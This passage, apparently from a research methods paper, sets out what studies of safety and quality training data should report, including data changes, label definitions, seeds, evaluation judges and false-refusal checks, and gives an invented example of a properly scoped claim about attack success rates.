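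An example's effect also depends on the base model, the rest of the training data and the order of the examples, so a developer can't safely assume that effects measured under one training recipe will hold under another. Checking predicted effects by retraining takes so much compute that it has mostly been done on small models. Data attribution can suggest which features of a safety set to distinguish, and the developer can then test those features by training on whole sets.

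### What to report

A paper that claims an effect of the amount or quality of training data should give readers enough information to know which intervention it tested:

- The change itself, including the old and new values in both examples and tokens, what the new data replaced, how often examples repeated, and at what stage and in what order the model saw them.
- The definition behind the label. For safety data, this means saying whether harmless lookalikes count and what form the responses take. For quality, it means naming the pool, the reference set, the negative examples, the classifier and the threshold.
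- The selection rule and the exact files. If the developer can't publish the files, they should keep them and describe their source and contents.
- The base model, the rest of the training data and the full settings, including the learning-rate schedule.
- The number of realizations and the number of seeds for each, with a separate result for every realization and not only an overall average.
- The tests and judges for each outcome, the temperature, and the number of repeated tests. A claim about safety should include false refusals and disguised requests.

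Fraser and colleagues remind reviewers that five runs of one model can be more informative than single runs of five models. Reviewers should weigh datasets against seeds similarly, preferring two seeds on each of six safety files to twelve seeds on one file.

A team that can run only one realization can still publish a sound result if its claim specifies the data it used. In the invented example, "raising safety data from 1% to 3% lowers attack success by 10 points" is too broad. A supportable version would be: "We replaced 2,000 randomly chosen task examples with 2,000 more safety examples from the source already in use. Attack success fell by 10 points for each of three sources, but comparisons between different sources ranged from a 50-point fall to a 30-point rise."
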